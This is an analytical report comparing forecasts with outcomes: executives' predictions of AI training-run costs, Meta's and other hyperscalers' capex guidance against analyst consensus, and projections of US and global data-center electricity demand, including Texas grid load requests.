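Executives also have information that trend models lack, such as which chips they have ordered, which leases they have signed and which runs are under way. Outsiders have only rough estimates for Claude and GPT-4.5, so when Amodei said in 2024 that billion-dollar models were in training, he may have known of runs that no outsider could identify. If so, the low outcome ratio reflects missing data. He would also be right if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion to train, the top of its estimated range.

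Equipment orders are a much better guide to the size of a company's clusters than to how it will use the chips two years later. xAI could predict the size of Colossus 2 because it was paying for it. Meta had enough chips for the training run Zuckerberg described but chose a much smaller one.

Executives' orders can also differ from their predictions. Amodei had predicted $100 billion clusters in interviews, but in February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that he was committing less to new capacity than the hyperscalers because even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. This was apparently too cautious for the company's needs. By April it had begun signing large new contracts, and by May it had agreed to rent Colossus 1, which Epoch AI thinks may have come at a large price premium.

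### Which statements people remember

People repeat the boldest predictions, which are more likely to be too high, so the eight statements in the table are not a random sample. Future Timeline's *AI training models will be "1,000x larger in three years"* (2023) put Suleyman's thousandfold prediction in its headline, while his more cautious and so far correct remark about $10 billion runs came later in the same interview. A search for famous predictions would probably miss that remark.

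Secrecy adds a second bias in the same direction, because undisclosed runs could make the true outcome higher than the known one, but not lower. The six statements about single runs also come from three men who shared an expectation about pretraining, so they provide much less evidence than six independent forecasts. A fair test would need every prediction an executive made, including the unremarkable ones. The closest thing to such a record is the spending guidance that listed companies update every quarter, whether or not the numbers are remarkable.

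## How did hyperscaler spending compare with company guidance and analysts' forecasts?

Meta's spending guidance has been much more accurate than executives' predictions about training runs. Its forecasts at the start of 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all within 17 percent of what it then spent. It spent less than planned in 2023 and more than planned in the next two years. Analysts were less accurate than Meta, and the hyperscalers' capex exceeded their consensus forecast by about 30 percent in 2024 and about 44 percent in 2025.

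### How companies issue guidance

Companies usually update their guidance when they report quarterly results. Meta's chief financial officer gives a range for the year's capital spending, then raises, lowers or narrows it during the year. The range is not binding, and Meta states in its releases that it has no obligation to update it.

The date of a forecast affects how hard it is to get right. Meta used to publish its first range for the next year's capital spending in October, 14 months before that year ended. Meta (2023) announced that it would instead wait for its fourth-quarter results in late January or early February, when the year has already started and the company knows what it spent in the previous one.

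Differences in definition can also look like forecasting errors. Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so its forecast for a financial year covers parts of two calendar years. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the asset manager Vanguard, shows hyperscalers' capex rising 73 percent, from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025. At that pace, moving a twelve-month period by six months changes its total by about 31 percent, so a perfect forecast for a July-to-June year would appear to be wrong by about that much if compared with calendar-year spending.

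Leases cause a smaller problem, at least for Meta. A finance lease is a rental contract that works much like a purchase on credit, for example because it covers most of a server's useful life. Meta counts its repayments on these leases as capex because it needs the equipment either way. The repayments made up $2.0 billion of its $39.2 billion in capex in 2024 and $2.5 billion of its $72.2 billion in 2025. A company that leases more of its data centers could report very different totals with and without these repayments. Capex excludes ordinary rentals, so when Meta rents computing power from another company's cloud, it records the cost as an expense.

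Companies can count a purchase as capex when the equipment arrives or when they pay for it. Meta reports the amount it paid during the year. At the end of 2024 it owed $7.1 billion for property and equipment, up from $4.1 billion a year earlier. Counting purchases on arrival would therefore have raised its 2024 capex by about $3 billion, or 8 percent.

Totals for hyperscaler spending don't all cover the same companies or costs. investingLive's *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies, Goldman says* (2026) gives a 2024 total of $360 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but this must be the 2025 figure. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the blogger Charles Fitzgerald (2026) says the four companies' $210 billion of spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84 percent of their 2024 total, which makes that total about $250 billion. Vanguard's figure for 2025 is 16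 percent higher than $360 billion, perhaps because it includes a fifth company.

None of these totals measures spending on AI alone. In January 2025, Meta (2025) expected most of that year's capital spending to go to its core business, although that business also uses AI to choose posts and ads. The four companies' totals also leave out spending by private developers and by OpenAI's partners in Stargate.

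Total capex diverged most from AI spending in 2023, the first year of the AI boom. Vanguard's total fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, even though new AI computing capacity grew roughly six-fold.

### Meta's forecasts and what it spent

Meta's guidance is the easiest to compare with actual spending, because its releases give a dollar range for the calendar year and always define capex the same way. The last column shows a naive forecast of four times Meta's spending in the final quarter of the previous year.

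| Year | Guidance the previous October | Guidance in January or February | Actual | Outcome ratio for January or February | Last quarter's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $34–39 billion | $30–33 billion | $28.1 billion | 0.89 | $36.9 billion |
| 2024 | $30–35 billion | $30–37 billion | $39.2 billion | 1.17 | $31.6 billion |
| 2025 | none | $60–65 billion | $72.2 billion | 1.16 | $59.4 billion |
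| 2026 | none | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion expected in October | 1.12 so far | $88.6 billion |

The outcome ratios use the middle of each range. Meta's spending grew an average of 1.6-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, the errors equal three to four months of growth.

**The 2023 cut**

In October 2022, Meta (2022) forecast capex of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023 and attributed nearly all of the growth to AI capacity. Capex had already risen from $19.2 billion in 2021 to about $32 billion in 2022. But Meta's revenue had fallen 4 percent from a year earlier, and in November it laid off about 11,000 employees.

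Meta then lowered the forecast repeatedly, first reducing the top of the range to $37 billion. In February 2023 it cut the whole range to $30–33 billion, saying it was moving to a cheaper data center design that could run both AI and other work (Meta, 2023). It had cancelled several data center projects and written off $1.3 billion of data center assets in one quarter. By October 2023 the range was $27–29 billion, and Meta spent $28.1 billion that year.

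Meta's 2023 spending was $5.9 billion below the bottom of its first guidance range and 23 percent below the middle. Its spending fell by $3.9 billion that year, which accounts for most of the fall of about $5 billion in Vanguard's total for the whole group.

The cut shows that announced plans can change. Even so, Meta's guidance at the start of 2023 was far more accurate than extrapolating the previous year's 66 percent growth, which would have given $53 billion, almost twice what Meta spent. A forecast of no change from 2022 would have been about as accurate as the guidance.

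Meta first forecast that it would spend $30 billion to $35 billion in 2024. In February, Meta (2024) raised the top of the range to $37 billion, citing its "evolving understanding" of how much AI capacity it would need. Meta spent $39.2 billion, 21 percent more than the middle of the first range. It spent $14.8 billion of that in the fourth quarter, up from $7.9 billion in the same quarter of 2023.

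In January 2025 Meta forecast capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for the year, at least 53 percent more than it spent in 2024. It spent $72.2 billion (Meta (2026)). Extending the previous year's 40 percent growth would have given $55 billion, so the company's forecast was about twice as close to the outcome as the trend.

### How far the consensus fell short

Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that at the start of both 2024 and 2025 the consensus implied that hyperscalers' capex would grow by about 20 percent. It grew by more than 50 percent in both years, so spending was at least 25 percent above the consensus each time.

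Vanguard's yearly totals allow a closer estimate if they cover a similar group of companies to Goldman's. The table compares the consensus with three rules that anyone could have applied in January.

| Forecast | 2024 | Outcome ratio | 2025 | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $154 billion | 1.56 | $241 billion | 1.73 |
| Consensus (about 20 percent growth) | $185 billion | 1.30 | $289 billion | 1.44 |
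| Average growth since 2020 | $180 billion | 1.34 | $303 billion | 1.37 |
| Last year's growth repeated | $149 billion | 1.62 | $377 billion | 1.10 |
| Actual | $241 billion | | $416 billion | |

The analysts' consensus was more accurate than a forecast of no change, but over 2024 and 2025 together it was no more accurate than extending average growth since 2020. Repeating the previous year's growth would have been the worst forecast for 2024, because spending had just fallen, and the best for 2025. The consensus was off by about half a year of growth in 2024 and almost three-quarters of a year in 2025, which are large errors for a one-year forecast.

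Analysts also kept expecting growth to slow. Hyperscalers spent 75 percent more in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and Goldman Sachs reported that analysts expected growth to slow to 49 percent in the next quarter and 25 percent by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the four largest companies spent 84 percent more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count.

Longer-range forecasts were further off. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that analysts raised their estimate of Alphabet's 2027 capex from $82 billion to $301 billion. They raised their estimates for Oracle by 262 percent, Meta by 162 percent, Amazon by 147 percent and Microsoft by 78 percent. Alphabet spent more in the first nine months of 2026 than analysts had originally forecast for all of 2027.

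### Did analysts do more than follow guidance?

The best test of analysts' own judgment is a forecast made just before a company publishes its guidance. In November 2024, Meta had told investors that its capex would increase again in 2025 but not by how much. The consensus forecast for 2025 was then $50.7 billion, $3 billion more than three months earlier, according to S&P Global (2025), a financial data company.

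Meta's guidance in January was about $12 billion above this consensus, and the outcome was another $10 billion above the guidance. More than half of the analysts' error therefore disappeared when Meta announced its plans. Before that, their forecast had been less accurate than simply assuming that 2024's growth would repeat. In February 2025, S&P Global reported that the much faster growth expected in capex had "caused some concern".

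The consensus estimate of the whole group's 2026 spending also rose as companies reported results, from $465 billion to $527 billion during the earnings season for the third quarter of 2025, an increase of 13 percent. By August 2026 it was about $800 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). If both estimates cover the same companies, analysts raised their 2026 forecast by half in less than eight months, and companies had already spent much of the money by August.

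Analysts' forecasts for a single quarter are closer and err in both directions. They expected Meta to spend $15.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024, and it spent $14.8 billion. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reported that analysts expected Microsoft to spend $50.7 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and that it spent $45.2 billion. The $5.5 billion gap is close to the $5 billion that Microsoft cut from its own 2026 forecast that month because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Analysts probably made the same mistake as the company, as one would expect if they had based their estimates on its guidance.

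The evidence suggests that analysts' forecasts for the coming year added little to company guidance, and that their forecasts for later years, for which companies had given no guidance, were much too low. This is only a partial test, since a full one would compare the consensus just after each January's guidance with the outcome for every company. Adding 15 percent to the middle of Meta's guidance range would have given an almost exactly correct forecast in 2024 and 2025, but would have made the 2023 forecast worse.

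In December 2025, one group of strategists at Goldman Sachs compared AI spending with technology booms of the past 150 years instead of starting from the companies. AI capex had recently equalled 0.8 percent of GDP, while spending in earlier booms had peaked at 1.5 percent or more. Matching the telecom boom of the late 1990s would take $700 billion in 2026, and the comparison suggested that the consensus could be up to $200 billion too low, which would put spending as high as $727 billion. This was a possibility rather than a prediction, but it was much closer than the consensus to the latest estimate of about $800 billion.

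### Why a company can forecast its own spending

Much of a year's capex depends on decisions from earlier years. A company secures land and power, puts up the building, then orders and installs the servers. A large data center takes one to two years to build, so by January a company has already started on most of the sites it will pay for that year. At the end of 2024, Meta already owed $7.1 billion for property and equipment, more than a tenth of its capex guidance for 2025.

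Guidance becomes even easier to get right as the year goes on. By the end of September, Meta had spent 71 percent of its eventual total in 2022 and 72 percent in 2023. Its October ranges, $32 billion to $33 billion for 2022 and $27 billion to $29 billion for 2023, both contained the outcome. But an outsider could have come almost as close by assuming that Meta would spend the same amount in the fourth quarter as in the third, which gives $32.3 billion for 2022 and $27.0 billion for 2023. Hitting the last range of the year therefore shows little skill, and the January or February range is a better test.

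Companies can still change their spending plans after January. They can cancel projects that have barely begun, as Meta did for 2023, although this can mean writing off money already spent. They can also add servers to buildings that are nearly ready, which is much faster than constructing new ones. Higher chip or memory prices would raise the cost of planned orders, and late deliveries push spending into the next year.

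Meta's capital spending was 23 percent below the middle of its first guidance range for 2023 and 21 percent above the middle of its first range for 2024. Meta gave each range in October of the previous year, so a company's own plans can change by more than a fifth in about 14 months.

Meta's capital spending guidance for 2025 was off by only 16 percent, while Zuckerberg's forecast for Llama 4 was seven times too high. This is probably because companies have to order servers well in advance but can decide later how to use them.

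### Do companies guide low on purpose?

Investors' reactions may give companies a reason to announce a cautious capex figure in January and raise it once the revenue has arrived. After the results for the third quarter of 2026, the four companies' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent. Microsoft's rose 4 percent in late trading after it reported less capex than analysts had expected, although its profit also beat their forecasts.

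Meta's guidance for 2024 and 2025 looks cautious in this sense. The middle of its early range was only 6 percent above the previous quarter's annualized pace in 2024 and 5 percent above it in 2025, even though spending was rising quickly. Meta then spent more than the top of the range in both years.

But Meta guided too high in 2023, when its early range was 12 percent above the outcome, so it did not always guide low. The middle of its 2026 range was 41 percent above the last quarter's pace, so that range did not just extend current spending. Either Meta had changed its approach or it had bigger plans that it was willing to announce.

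The guidance errors in all four years could have arisen without anyone trying to mislead investors. Finance departments build budgets from projects that managers have already approved. Managers approve more projects during the year in a boom and cancel some in a downturn, so guidance based on those budgets would be too low when spending is speeding up and too high when it is slowing down. Meta's explanation in February 2024, that its view of its AI needs was changing, is consistent with this.

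Whichever explanation is right, forecasts are too low when spending rises and too high when it falls. Adding a fixed margin to every forecast would not correct this, and forecasters would still face the hard part, which is predicting when the boom will speed up or end.

### The plans for 2026

The four companies' forecasts for 2026 can't yet be compared with full-year spending. In January they totaled at least $640 billion, including Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft. After the first-quarter results the total was up to $725 billion, which investingLive mistakenly reported as the figure for 2025. In July it rose to between $720 billion and $745 billion. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) and Fitzgerald both give a total of $720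 billion to $740 billion.

The table compares these forecasts with the spending so far, in billions of dollars. The figures for the first nine months come from a Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, and those for the third quarter come from Finance.ua. The last column is the midpoint of the October guidance minus spending through September.

| Company | January guidance | July guidance | October guidance | Spent by September | Third quarter alone | Left for the fourth quarter |
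|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 176 | 76 | 44 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 132 | over 50 | 68 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 83 | 35 | 57 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 | 106 | 45 | 64 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | 497 | 207 | 233 |

The total looks attainable, since the companies will spend about $704 billion by this count if they repeat their third-quarter spending in the fourth. Fitzgerald puts spending to September at more than $515 billion and third-quarter spending at more than $210 billion, which would give more than $725 billion on the same assumption. His higher figures probably include more of the leases. If so, Microsoft's remaining $64 billion is also too high.

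The individual forecasts look much less certain than their sum. To finish the year at $220 billion, Amazon would have to cut its spending by more than 40 percent in a single quarter. Either its October figure was out of date when Fitzgerald listed it or Amazon defines its guidance differently. To reach even the bottom of its new range, Meta would have to spend about $52 billion in the fourth quarter, roughly 50 percent more than in the third. If Amazon overshoots and Meta falls short, the total could still be almost right, which would make the companies' guidance look more accurate than it was.

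The January forecasts were already too low by October. The middle of the range had risen by about 10 percent for Amazon, 11 percent for Alphabet and 12 percent for Meta. These revisions were smaller in percentage terms than Meta's errors in the previous two years, but Amazon's increase alone was $20 billion, more than Meta spent in 2021.

Analysts again expect growth in spending to slow. Vanguard's chart shows hyperscalers' capex rising from $777 billion in 2026, which must still be partly an estimate, to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts also assumed a slowdown for 2024, 2025 and 2026, and were wrong each time. iTiger reports that Goldman Sachs strategists consider the 2027 figure "likely too conservative".

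There is more reason to expect a slowdown this time, because the companies are running out of their own money to invest. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operations generated $144 billion more cash than they spent on capex. In the same months of 2026, the surplus was $1.3 billion. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45 billion more on capex than their operations generated. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta planned to raise $95 billion. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs had expected supply bottlenecks or investors' appetite to limit capex before cash flow did. Any further growth in capex will now depend much more on investors.

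## How did forecasts of data-center electricity demand compare with observed load?

Forecasts of data-center electricity use have been both too high and too low. Around 2000 and again in 2015, researchers and commentators warned that computing could use half of all electricity, but its share never came close to that. In 2016, just before AI servers began to spread, Berkeley Lab projected almost flat US demand, which proved too low. Grid operators' forecasts from 2022 were also too low, and those they published in 2025 and 2026 are probably much too high.

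### What the numbers count

Grid planners care most about peak demand, the highest power draw, because they need enough power plants and lines to meet it. Peak demand and total energy use can change independently. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025), a presentation by executives of the Texas grid operator ERCOT, compares two periods that both peaked at 69.7 GW, though one used 24 percent more energy than the other.

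The load factor, the average draw divided by the peak, connects the two measures. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies, gives a load factor of about 60 percent for the whole US system. The utility Dominion reported 82 percent for its large data centers in Virginia. The table converts Smith and colleagues' central forecast for US data centers into four measures.

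| Measure | 2024 | 2030 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy over the year | 192 TWh | 649 TWh | 457 TWh |
| Average draw | 22 GW | 74 GW | 52 GW |
| Peak draw, at an 82 percent load factor | 27 GW | 90 GW | 64 GW |
| Grid connections, at 50 percent average use | 44 GW | 148 GW | 104 GW |

Data-center operators request larger connections than they use, so an accurate forecast of connection capacity would appear wrong by a factor of two if compared with average power draw.

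Nobody meters US data centers as a group. Utilities record sales by type of customer, and many data centers count as commercial customers along with offices and shops. Smith and colleagues therefore estimate the total by multiplying the number of servers, storage devices and network switches in use by the average power each one draws, then adding cooling and other overheads. Other modelers get very different results. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 366 TWh for 2025, while Smith and colleagues' figures for 2024 and 2028 imply about 240 TWh, assuming steady growth between those years. A forecast can therefore look 50 percent wrong only because it is compared with an estimate from a different model.

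### Why the early alarms were wrong

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes that half of the US electric grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked the calculation and concluded that it overstated the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. Half of US supply is roughly 2,000 TWh a year. US data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, with little growth since 2010, according to ITPro's *Data center power demand to triple in US off AI boom*. That figure excludes home and office computers, but they would have had to use more than thirty times as much electricity as data centers for the prediction to hold.

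Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler made a similar forecast for the world in 2015. In their worst case, communication technology, which includes data centers, networks and people's devices, would use 51 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. In their expected case, data centers alone would use about 3,000 TWh that year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers used about 415 TWh in 2024. If their electricity use grew as fast worldwide as Smith and colleagues expect it to grow in the US, it would reach about 1,400 TWh in 2030, less than half of Andrae and Edler's expected case.

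Both forecasts went wrong on efficiency. The electricity needed per unit of computing fell almost as fast as the amount of computing rose. Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated in the journal Science in 2020 that data centers worldwide did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6 percent more electricity, which implies that electricity per unit of computing fell by about a fifth a year on average.

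Much of the gain came from eliminating waste. An idle server still draws a good part of its full power, so moving the work of several mostly idle machines onto one busy machine saves most of their electricity. Companies also moved computing from small server rooms to large, specialized data centers, which need much less cooling for the same work. The IEA, in a text republished by REGlobal, found that this shift was faster from 2005 to 2015 than afterwards.

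Savings of this kind run out. If a server room uses as much electricity for cooling and other overheads as for its computers, cutting the overhead to a fifth of the computers' use reduces total use by 40 percent. Eliminating the remaining overhead would reduce the new total by only 17 percent. According to the IEA, growth in data centers' electricity use sped up from 3 percent a year between 2005 and 2015 to 10 percent a year between 2015 and 2024. Andrae and Edler were therefore right that the flat period would end, though they greatly overestimated the growth that would follow.

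### The 2016 projection and the arrival of AI servers

Berkeley Lab's 2016 report estimated that US data centers used 70 TWh in 2014 and projected 73 TWh for 2020, a 4 percent rise. The lab later found that they had already used 76 TWh in 2018. Growth at a constant percentage rate from there to 176 TWh in 2023 would give about 106 TWh for 2020. Growth probably sped up over those years, so actual use in 2020 was most likely between 76 and 106 TWh, or 1.0 to 1.5 times the projection.

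Berkeley Lab's forecast underestimated growth in data-center electricity use by more than was first apparent, because its estimate for 2014, the starting point, was too high. The lab has since lowered that estimate to 58 TWh. Measured from the revised figure, use rose 31 percent in the four years to 2018, whereas the lab had forecast a rise of 4 percent over six years.

The lab attributes the growth largely to AI servers, which draw far more power than ordinary ones. Arman Shehabi, who led the work, said in a Berkeley Lab release (2025), "There's so much difference in the industry" between 2016 and now. Koomey and Masanet, who had documented the efficiency gains, worked with Smith on the 2024 report that found demand had tripled, so the new finding did not simply come from replacing researchers who had trusted too much in efficiency.

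That report's range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028 cannot yet be checked against actual use. Smith and colleagues later estimated 2024 use at 192 TWh, which is at the low end of what the report had projected for that year. Use would have to grow 14 percent a year from 2024 to reach the bottom of the 2028 range and 32 percent a year to reach the top.

The inputs to the forecast have changed much more than the result. Between the two reports, market researchers cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, and later raised their forecasts of revenue from the chips, because buyers are moving to fewer, more expensive chips that each use more power. Smith and colleagues nevertheless expect 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the old range. Electricity use could fall below expectations in 2024 even though hyperscalers spent about 30 percent more than analysts had forecast, because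 chips draw power only after they are installed and put to work.

### The IEA's range for 2026

In January 2024 the IEA forecast that data centers, AI and cryptocurrencies would together use 620 to 1,050 TWh worldwide in 2026. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) quotes the forecast, which has a base case of just over 800 TWh, up from 460 TWh in 2022. The base case looks far too high next to the 415 TWh that the IEA later reported for 2024, because use would have to almost double in two years.

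Most of that gap comes from a difference in scope. The 415 TWh excludes cryptocurrency mining, which used 110 of the 460 TWh in 2022, as The Verge reported. The 2026 base case for data centers alone would be about 690 TWh if mining used the same amount as in 2022, or about 610 TWh if mining grew in step with everything else. To reach those levels, data centers' electricity use would have to grow 21 to 29 percent a year from 2024. They would use about 500 TWh in 2026 at the previous decade's growth rate of 10 percent a year, and about 645 TWh at the rate Smith and colleagues expect for the United States. The outcome will probably be in the lower half of the range, and the base case was right only if data centers' electricity use is growing as fast in the rest of the world as in the United States.

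The IEA's starting point was uncertain too. Its 2022 estimate of 460 TWh comes to 350 TWh for data centers without mining, but its *World Energy Outlook* later in 2024 gave 240 to 340 TWh, excluding networks and mining, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024*. Growth to 415 TWh in 2024 was 9 percent a year from 350 TWh, or 20 percent from 290 TWh, the middle of the lower estimate. The base case had implied 15 percent, which was too high if the first baseline is right and too low if the second is.

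For the United States, the same publication forecast a rise from 200 TWh in 2022 to almost 260 TWh in 2026, as S&P Global reported at the time. Smith and colleagues' path gives about 300 TWh for 2026, which would make the forecast 13 percent too low. The starting figure was doubtful here too, because the IEA later estimated that US data centers used about 180 TWh in 2024, less than its earlier figure of 200 TWh for 2022.

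Forecasts of electricity use by AI servers alone are even harder to test. Alex de Vries estimated in the journal Joule in 2023 that Nvidia could sell 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027, and that those servers would use 85 to 134 TWh a year if they ran constantly at full power. The number of servers looks plausible. According to market researchers' data presented by Smith and colleagues, US shipments of AI chips were just over seven million in 2024, 73 percent of them graphics chips, and are expected to reach 19 million in 2030. With eight chips to a server, steady growth would mean about one million servers with graphics chips in 2027 in the US alone.

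De Vries's electricity figure has no outcome to compare it with, and Wilson and colleagues point out that no publicly available utility forecast tracks AI separately. The figure covers only one year's sales, whereas Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in service for five years. People who quoted it as AI's total electricity use in 2027 therefore left out every server sold earlier. However, servers that answer users' requests rarely run at full power, which reduces their electricity use.

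### National forecasts and the growth so far

Wilson and colleagues add up the forecasts that US utilities and grid operators file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Expected five-year growth in summer peak demand was 24 GW in the 2022 filings, 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Some of the last jump occurs because the 2025 total includes updates from newer planning documents, while the 2024 total does not. Grid Strategies had already found another 61 GW of growth in such documents in 2024, Utility Dive reported. With updates included in both years, the forecast rose about 30 percent, from 127 GW to 166 GW, rather than 160 percent.

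The older forecasts were too low. In 2022 utilities expected the national peak to rise by 18 GW by 2025, to 822 GW. The 2025 filings put that year's peak at 829 GW, which meant growth of 25 GW. Wilson and colleagues treat the 2025 figure as the actual peak, although it is also a forecast. The peak was less than 1 percent higher than expected, but the growth was nearly 40 percent higher, and utilities build new plants and lines to meet growth.

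Total electricity use gives a better check on the newer forecasts. The 2022 filings implied that it would grow 3.7 percent in total between 2025 and 2030, or 0.7 percent a year, while the 2025 filings imply more than 5 percent a year. In November 2026 the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) put use at 4,216 TWh in 2025 and forecast 4,306 TWh for 2026 and 4,370 TWh for 2027, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*. That is growth of 2.1 percent in 2026 and 1.5 percent in 2027, well above what utilities expected in 2022 but well below what they expected in 2025. Use would have to grow by about 8 percent a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach the level implied by the 2025 filings.

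The EIA expects sales to commercial customers to rise by 54 TWh in 2026, but in Smith and colleagues' projection, data centers alone would use about 59 TWh more. Either offices and shops are using less, data centers are growing more slowly than projected, or much of their power isn't counted in commercial sales.

Utilities' filings imply roughly 90 GW of data-center growth by 2030, which Wilson and colleagues think is about 25 GW too high. The investment bank TD Cowen projected 65 GW from expected chip shipments, and the tracking firm Cleanview counted about 60 GW of projects due to open before 2029. TD Cowen made its estimate in 2024, before two years in which AI spending beat forecasts, so it might be out of date. But Smith and colleagues' newer model, with data to November 2025, gives a similar result. Its central case implies about 57 GW of extra peak demand between 2025 and 2030 at Dominion's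 load factor.

Another sign of exaggeration in the filings is that their forecasts of extra energy and extra peak demand imply a load factor of 96 percent for all new demand. Even large data centers don't reach that, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that some utilities assumed their new customers would run at full power all the time.

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., raised its forecast for its 2030 peak from 154 GW in 2022 to 184 GW in 2025. In January 2026 it lowered its forecasts for the years to 2032, partly because it had vetted data-center requests more strictly. According to the American Public Power Association, the change for large customers reduced the expected peak for summer 2026 by 0.7 percent (about 1 GW).

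### Texas and the load that did not appear

Texas has had the largest forecasts and has published the best evidence on how much of the requested load actually arrives.

| Forecast made in | Basis | Year forecast | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Federal filing | 2030 | 85 GW |
| 2024 | Range in ERCOT's transmission plan | 2030 | 130 to 148 GW |
| April 2025 | Utilities' figures, undiscounted | 2030 | 208 GW |
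| 2025 | Federal filing | 2030 | 139 GW |
| April 2026 | Utilities' figures, undiscounted | 2029 | 278 GW |
| April 2026 | Utilities' figures, undiscounted | 2032 | 368 GW |

The 2022 forecast proved too low within about a year, when Texas set a record peak of 85.5 GW in August 2023, slightly above the level forecast for 2030. The next forecasts were too high. In April 2025 the utilities' figures implied a peak of 94 GW that year, but the 2023 record still stood a year later, so the figures were at least 9 percent too high only a few months ahead. For 2026 the utilities' figures implied a peak of 109 GW. The highest peak by the end of June that year was 82.8 GW, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview June 2026* (2026), although the hottest weeks of summer were still to come.

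Measured by energy use instead, demand in Texas has grown quickly. ERCOT (2026) reports that customers used more than 488 TWh in 2025, about 5.7 percent more than in 2024, after average growth of 5 percent a year since 2021. The 2022 filing had forecast 497 TWh for 2030, a level Texas will probably reach several years early. Growth may have slowed since. In May 2026, Texas generated only 1.6 percent more electricity than a year earlier and its monthly peak was slightly lower, though a single month depends heavily on the weather.

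A 2023 Texas law helped inflate the later forecasts. After it passed, ERCOT changed its rules and had to accept a letter from a utility's officer as evidence of future demand, even if the customer had signed no contract. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of projects supported by such letters for 2030 rose from 92 to 281, and expected data-center demand for 2030 rose from 30 GW to 78 GW.

Vegas and colleagues responded by checking what had happened to earlier requests. Data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 had drawn 49.8 percent of the power they asked for. Of the load promised in officers' letters for 2024, 55.4 percent was in service by February 2025. New large customers were about 220 days late on average. ERCOT used these findings to discount expected load, so its *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) counts a 100 MW data center with only an officer's letter as 27.6 MW (100 × 0.554 ×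 0.498). The expected peak for 2031 fell from 218 GW to between 150 and 156 GW.

The discount could be too large. Some data centers that opened in 2023 or 2024 were probably still adding servers, so their draw may rise towards the amount they requested. Projects that were not in service by February 2025 may have been delayed rather than cancelled. Both percentages also come from only a few years of data, which predate most gigawatt-sized AI sites.

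ERCOT used more cautious assumptions to forecast electricity sales for its own budget, which depends on a fee it collects on each unit. It assumed a year's delay and counted only 20 percent of the energy promised in officers' letters. The same 100 MW data center would then count as about 10 MW.

In 2026 the requests grew too large to use for planning. In its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), ERCOT asked regulators for permission to replace the 368 GW figure, which is more than four times the record peak. It had said when publishing the figure that this was "not a prediction of what will be built". ERCOT offered two replacements. One would have scaled promised computing load by the share that had actually started up. The other, which ERCOT preferred and the regulators chose in June, counts only mature projects whose connection studies are complete.

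Companies had requested about 450 GW, and ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to be either mature enough to count or advanced enough for a new joint study of how much load the grid can serve. Adding even that much would more than double the state's record peak. ERCOT reported that in April the individual peaks of the large customers already running added up to only 5.9 GW, so their combined draw at any one moment was lower. Another 3.2 GW had permission to start.

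Meeting the larger forecasts would also require new supply. The utilities' April 2025 figures showed peak demand growing by 26 GW a year until 2028. Texas added about 16 GW of supply in 2025, mostly solar panels and batteries, which contribute much less than their rated capacity on a still evening.

### Why connection requests exceed what gets built

A developer who wants one data center can request power from several utilities, each of which counts the whole project, and build wherever the connection comes first. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many Texas requests as "phantom" loads from hyperscalers comparing multiple sites. Requests have also been cheap compared with the value of an early place in the queue, so speculators can apply before they have a customer or the money to build.

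The utility AEP, which serves parts of Virginia, Texas and other states, also had far more requests than commitments. In 2025 it had requests for 190 GW of new demand, five times the size of its system, but customers had made financial commitments for only 24 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global. AEP based its forecast on the 24 GW.

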